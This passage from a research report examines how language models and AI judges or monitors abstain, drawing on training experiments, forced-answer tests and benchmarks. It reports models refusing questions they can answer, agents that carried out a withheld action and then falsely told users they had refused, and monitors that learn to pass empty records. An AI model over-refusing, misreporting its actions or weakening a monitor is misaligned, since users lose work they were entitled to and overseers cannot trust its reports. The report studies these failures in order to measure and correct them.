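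The same thing happened with questions of the form "In what country is X?" After training with the strict judges, Llama refused 83% of those it had reliably answered before, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. But both categories came from one dataset, and the effect was weaker in smaller models. Nobody has tested whether a judge would start abstaining on whole categories in this way. It seems possible if, for example, a developer used a strict model to check a judge's training verdicts and that model was slightly less sure about database deletions than about everything else.

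### A vote of judges and other remedies

A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected many of the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer on this dataset, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. At the 35% setting, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. A looser vote would have rejected only two to four of them, fewer than single judges that accepted as many wrong answers. Yue and Vance didn't train with the looser vote, so voting may still be useful at moderate strictness.

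A better remedy in these tests used no judge. Before training, the untrained model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, training rewarded that answer, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". On average over both models and three datasets, the result was within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. Training with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher and lost no capitals, so a much stronger judge is the better choice if the developer can afford one.

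Rewarding agreement among a model's samples fails when the model is consistently wrong. On one dataset, when 20 to 25 of Qwen's samples matched, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, and training on those answers left the model answering too often. Like KARL and TIAR, this method would teach a monitor that passes every empty record to keep doing so.

Before training, a developer who uses a judge can check for overuse by counting, for each kind of question, how often the judge rejects answers that the model gives consistently. The kinds need to be narrow, as the results for capitals show. The strict judges rejected only 18% of the reliable right answers about capitals in the training set, the lowest share of ten types, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. But on new capital questions, mostly about little-known places and former states, Llama declined to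 give 87% of the answers it had been sure of.

### The forced-answer test

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so the capitals were still stored in the model. Che and colleagues' collapsed trivia models also still contained most of the answers they did not give.

That 94% is for capitals chosen because the model knew them before training, so it doesn't represent refusals in general. Across all the test questions that models trained with the strict Qwen judge refused, forced answers were right 35% of the time. The reward makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so many of those refusals were sensible, whereas the model would have been right on nearly all the capitals.

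Forcing a model to answer can also show that it has lost knowledge. In four training runs, Qwen models graded with an answer key that often rejected valid answers ended up responding "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, these models were right on 4% of the questions, compared with 26% before training. Lowering a confidence threshold wouldn't fix such a model.

The same test should work for a judge, but it needs stricter controls, because a judge with two verdicts can often be right by guessing or by passing everything. A developer could run the test as follows:

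1. Collect complete records on which the judge abstained, with equal numbers of good and bad runs.
2. Ask for a verdict again with "cannot tell" unavailable.
3. Do the same with copies that lack the decisive evidence.
4. Compare the accuracy on the complete records with Chow's threshold, and with the accuracy on the copies.

Suppose an error costs three times as much as a right verdict earns, so that the threshold is 75%. These hypothetical results would call for different responses:

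| Right on complete records | Right on thinned copies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 50% | The judge can use the evidence and is abstaining too much |
| 60% | 50% | The cases are hard for this judge, and abstaining is reasonable |
| 92% | 90% | Something else in the record reveals the answer |

The developer should also break these results down by kind of case, since an average of 60% could combine 95% on payments with 50% on everything else.

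Blocking the words "cannot tell" during generation leaves the prompt unchanged, but models may find another way to refuse. Yue and Vance therefore blocked the start of each new refusal, for up to five rounds. A developer who can't control generation can remove "cannot tell" from the prompt's list of allowed outputs, but changing the prompt may change the verdict. If the judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning may also need to be regenerated, because a verdict forced after the judge has argued for abstaining may be a poor guide to what it could have decided.

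Before running the test, the developer should check that the abstentions came from the judge and not from a validation rule in the surrounding software. A high score doesn't show why the judge abstained, since a judge whose owner had trained it to pretend to be uncertain would score well too.

### When a low guessing rate is ambiguous

Most abstention benchmarks were built to catch models that answer too often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions had false premises or no known answer, and others lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it.

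Recall varied from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and larger Llama models were hardly better than small ones. Abstentions were usually justified, so the main problem was too few of them. Another model graded the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they had been trained. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and Gu and colleagues later found much the same. However, two pairs of models provide limited evidence about reasoning training in general, and all the models are now old.

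More recent figures show large differences between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent benchmarking firm, includes what the firm calls a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is roughly how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's models have guessed far more often, but Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those two rates come from an older version of the test with different questions, so they aren't directly comparable with Gemini's.

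A model with a high guessing rate can still make few errors overall. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and didn't fully answer the other 9%, so its guessing rate was about 12/21, or 57%.

A low rate is just as ambiguous, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The very small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate counts every declined question as one the model couldn't answer, including any it could have answered correctly. Forcing Gemini 4 Argon to answer the questions it declined would show whether its 4% reflects good judgement or excessive caution.

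### Paired tasks

A test built from paired tasks measures both abstaining too often and abstaining too rarely in a single score. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, such as a missing detail or a failed tool.

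An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. If an agent ignores the content and acts with probability *a*, it passes with probability

*a*(1 − *a*),

which is at most 25%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
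| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, but it was practically tied with Claude Opus 4.7, which acted less often and abstained more. The paired score alone would not show this difference, so a developer also needs the two separate rates. A monitor that misses misconduct may have the same paired score as one that overloads reviewers, even though the two need opposite corrections.

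The type of problem made a large difference. On average, the agents passed 67% of the pairs in which a necessary tool was missing but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. When an agent came across the problem during the task and failed to abstain, it had already seen the relevant tool result 74% of the time. As in Xu's study of fact-checking judges, the agents often had the information, but it didn't change their decision.

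A stated refusal can also be misleading. In 115 runs, the agent took the action it should have withheld and then told the user that it had refused or needed clarification. Liu and colleagues caught most of these runs by checking the tool calls as well as the final message. A developer of a monitor should likewise check whether the run went ahead after a "cannot tell".

These agents were doing tasks, not judging records, and the models date from before mid-2026. But the design also suits judges. A developer could score full records and their thinned copies in the same way, passing a pair only if the judge gives the right verdict on the full record and abstains on the thinned copy. With two equally common verdicts, a judge that ignored the record would pass at most 12.5% of the pairs, because it would have to guess the verdict as well as when to abstain.

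### Changing the threshold in the prompt

Under Chow's rule, a judge should abstain more when its instructions state a larger penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts gave only the rule, while others also told the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". For comparison, Moon had each model answer every question, then used software to discard the answers whose estimated probability of being right was below the threshold. The table shows average abstention rates on the same 500 factual questions.

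| Stated threshold | Rule only | Rule and added line | Threshold applied by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% | 54% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% | 83% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% | 96% |

The added line greatly increased abstention, from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. Changing the threshold had almost no effect, and with the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. The models were mostly responding to the wording, but an evaluator who saw only the jump in abstention might conclude that they had become careful about errors.

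At the 50% threshold, the added line clearly caused overuse. The models answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The software accepted 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right, and scored higher because even the less certain answers were worth giving on average. But its advantage depended on good calibration. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set at the 75% threshold, it scored lower than it would have by never answering.

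Using Moon's design, a developer can check a judge by running the same cases at several stated thresholds and looking for cases where the judge abstains at a low threshold but gives a verdict at a higher one. That should never happen if the judge's beliefs stay the same. With the rule alone, it happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on up to 40% for one model. Passing the check isn't enough, because a judge that always abstains would also pass.

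In eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 5 points when the prompt included the added line. Larger models may do better, since the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' own test did abstain more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, they still scored below a model that never answers.

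Even abstention learned in training can depend on the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75% the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added a line to the prompt asking for a reply of a few words, the model answered more than 93%. A developer should therefore measure both abstention rates with the exact prompt the judge will use, and again whenever that prompt changes.
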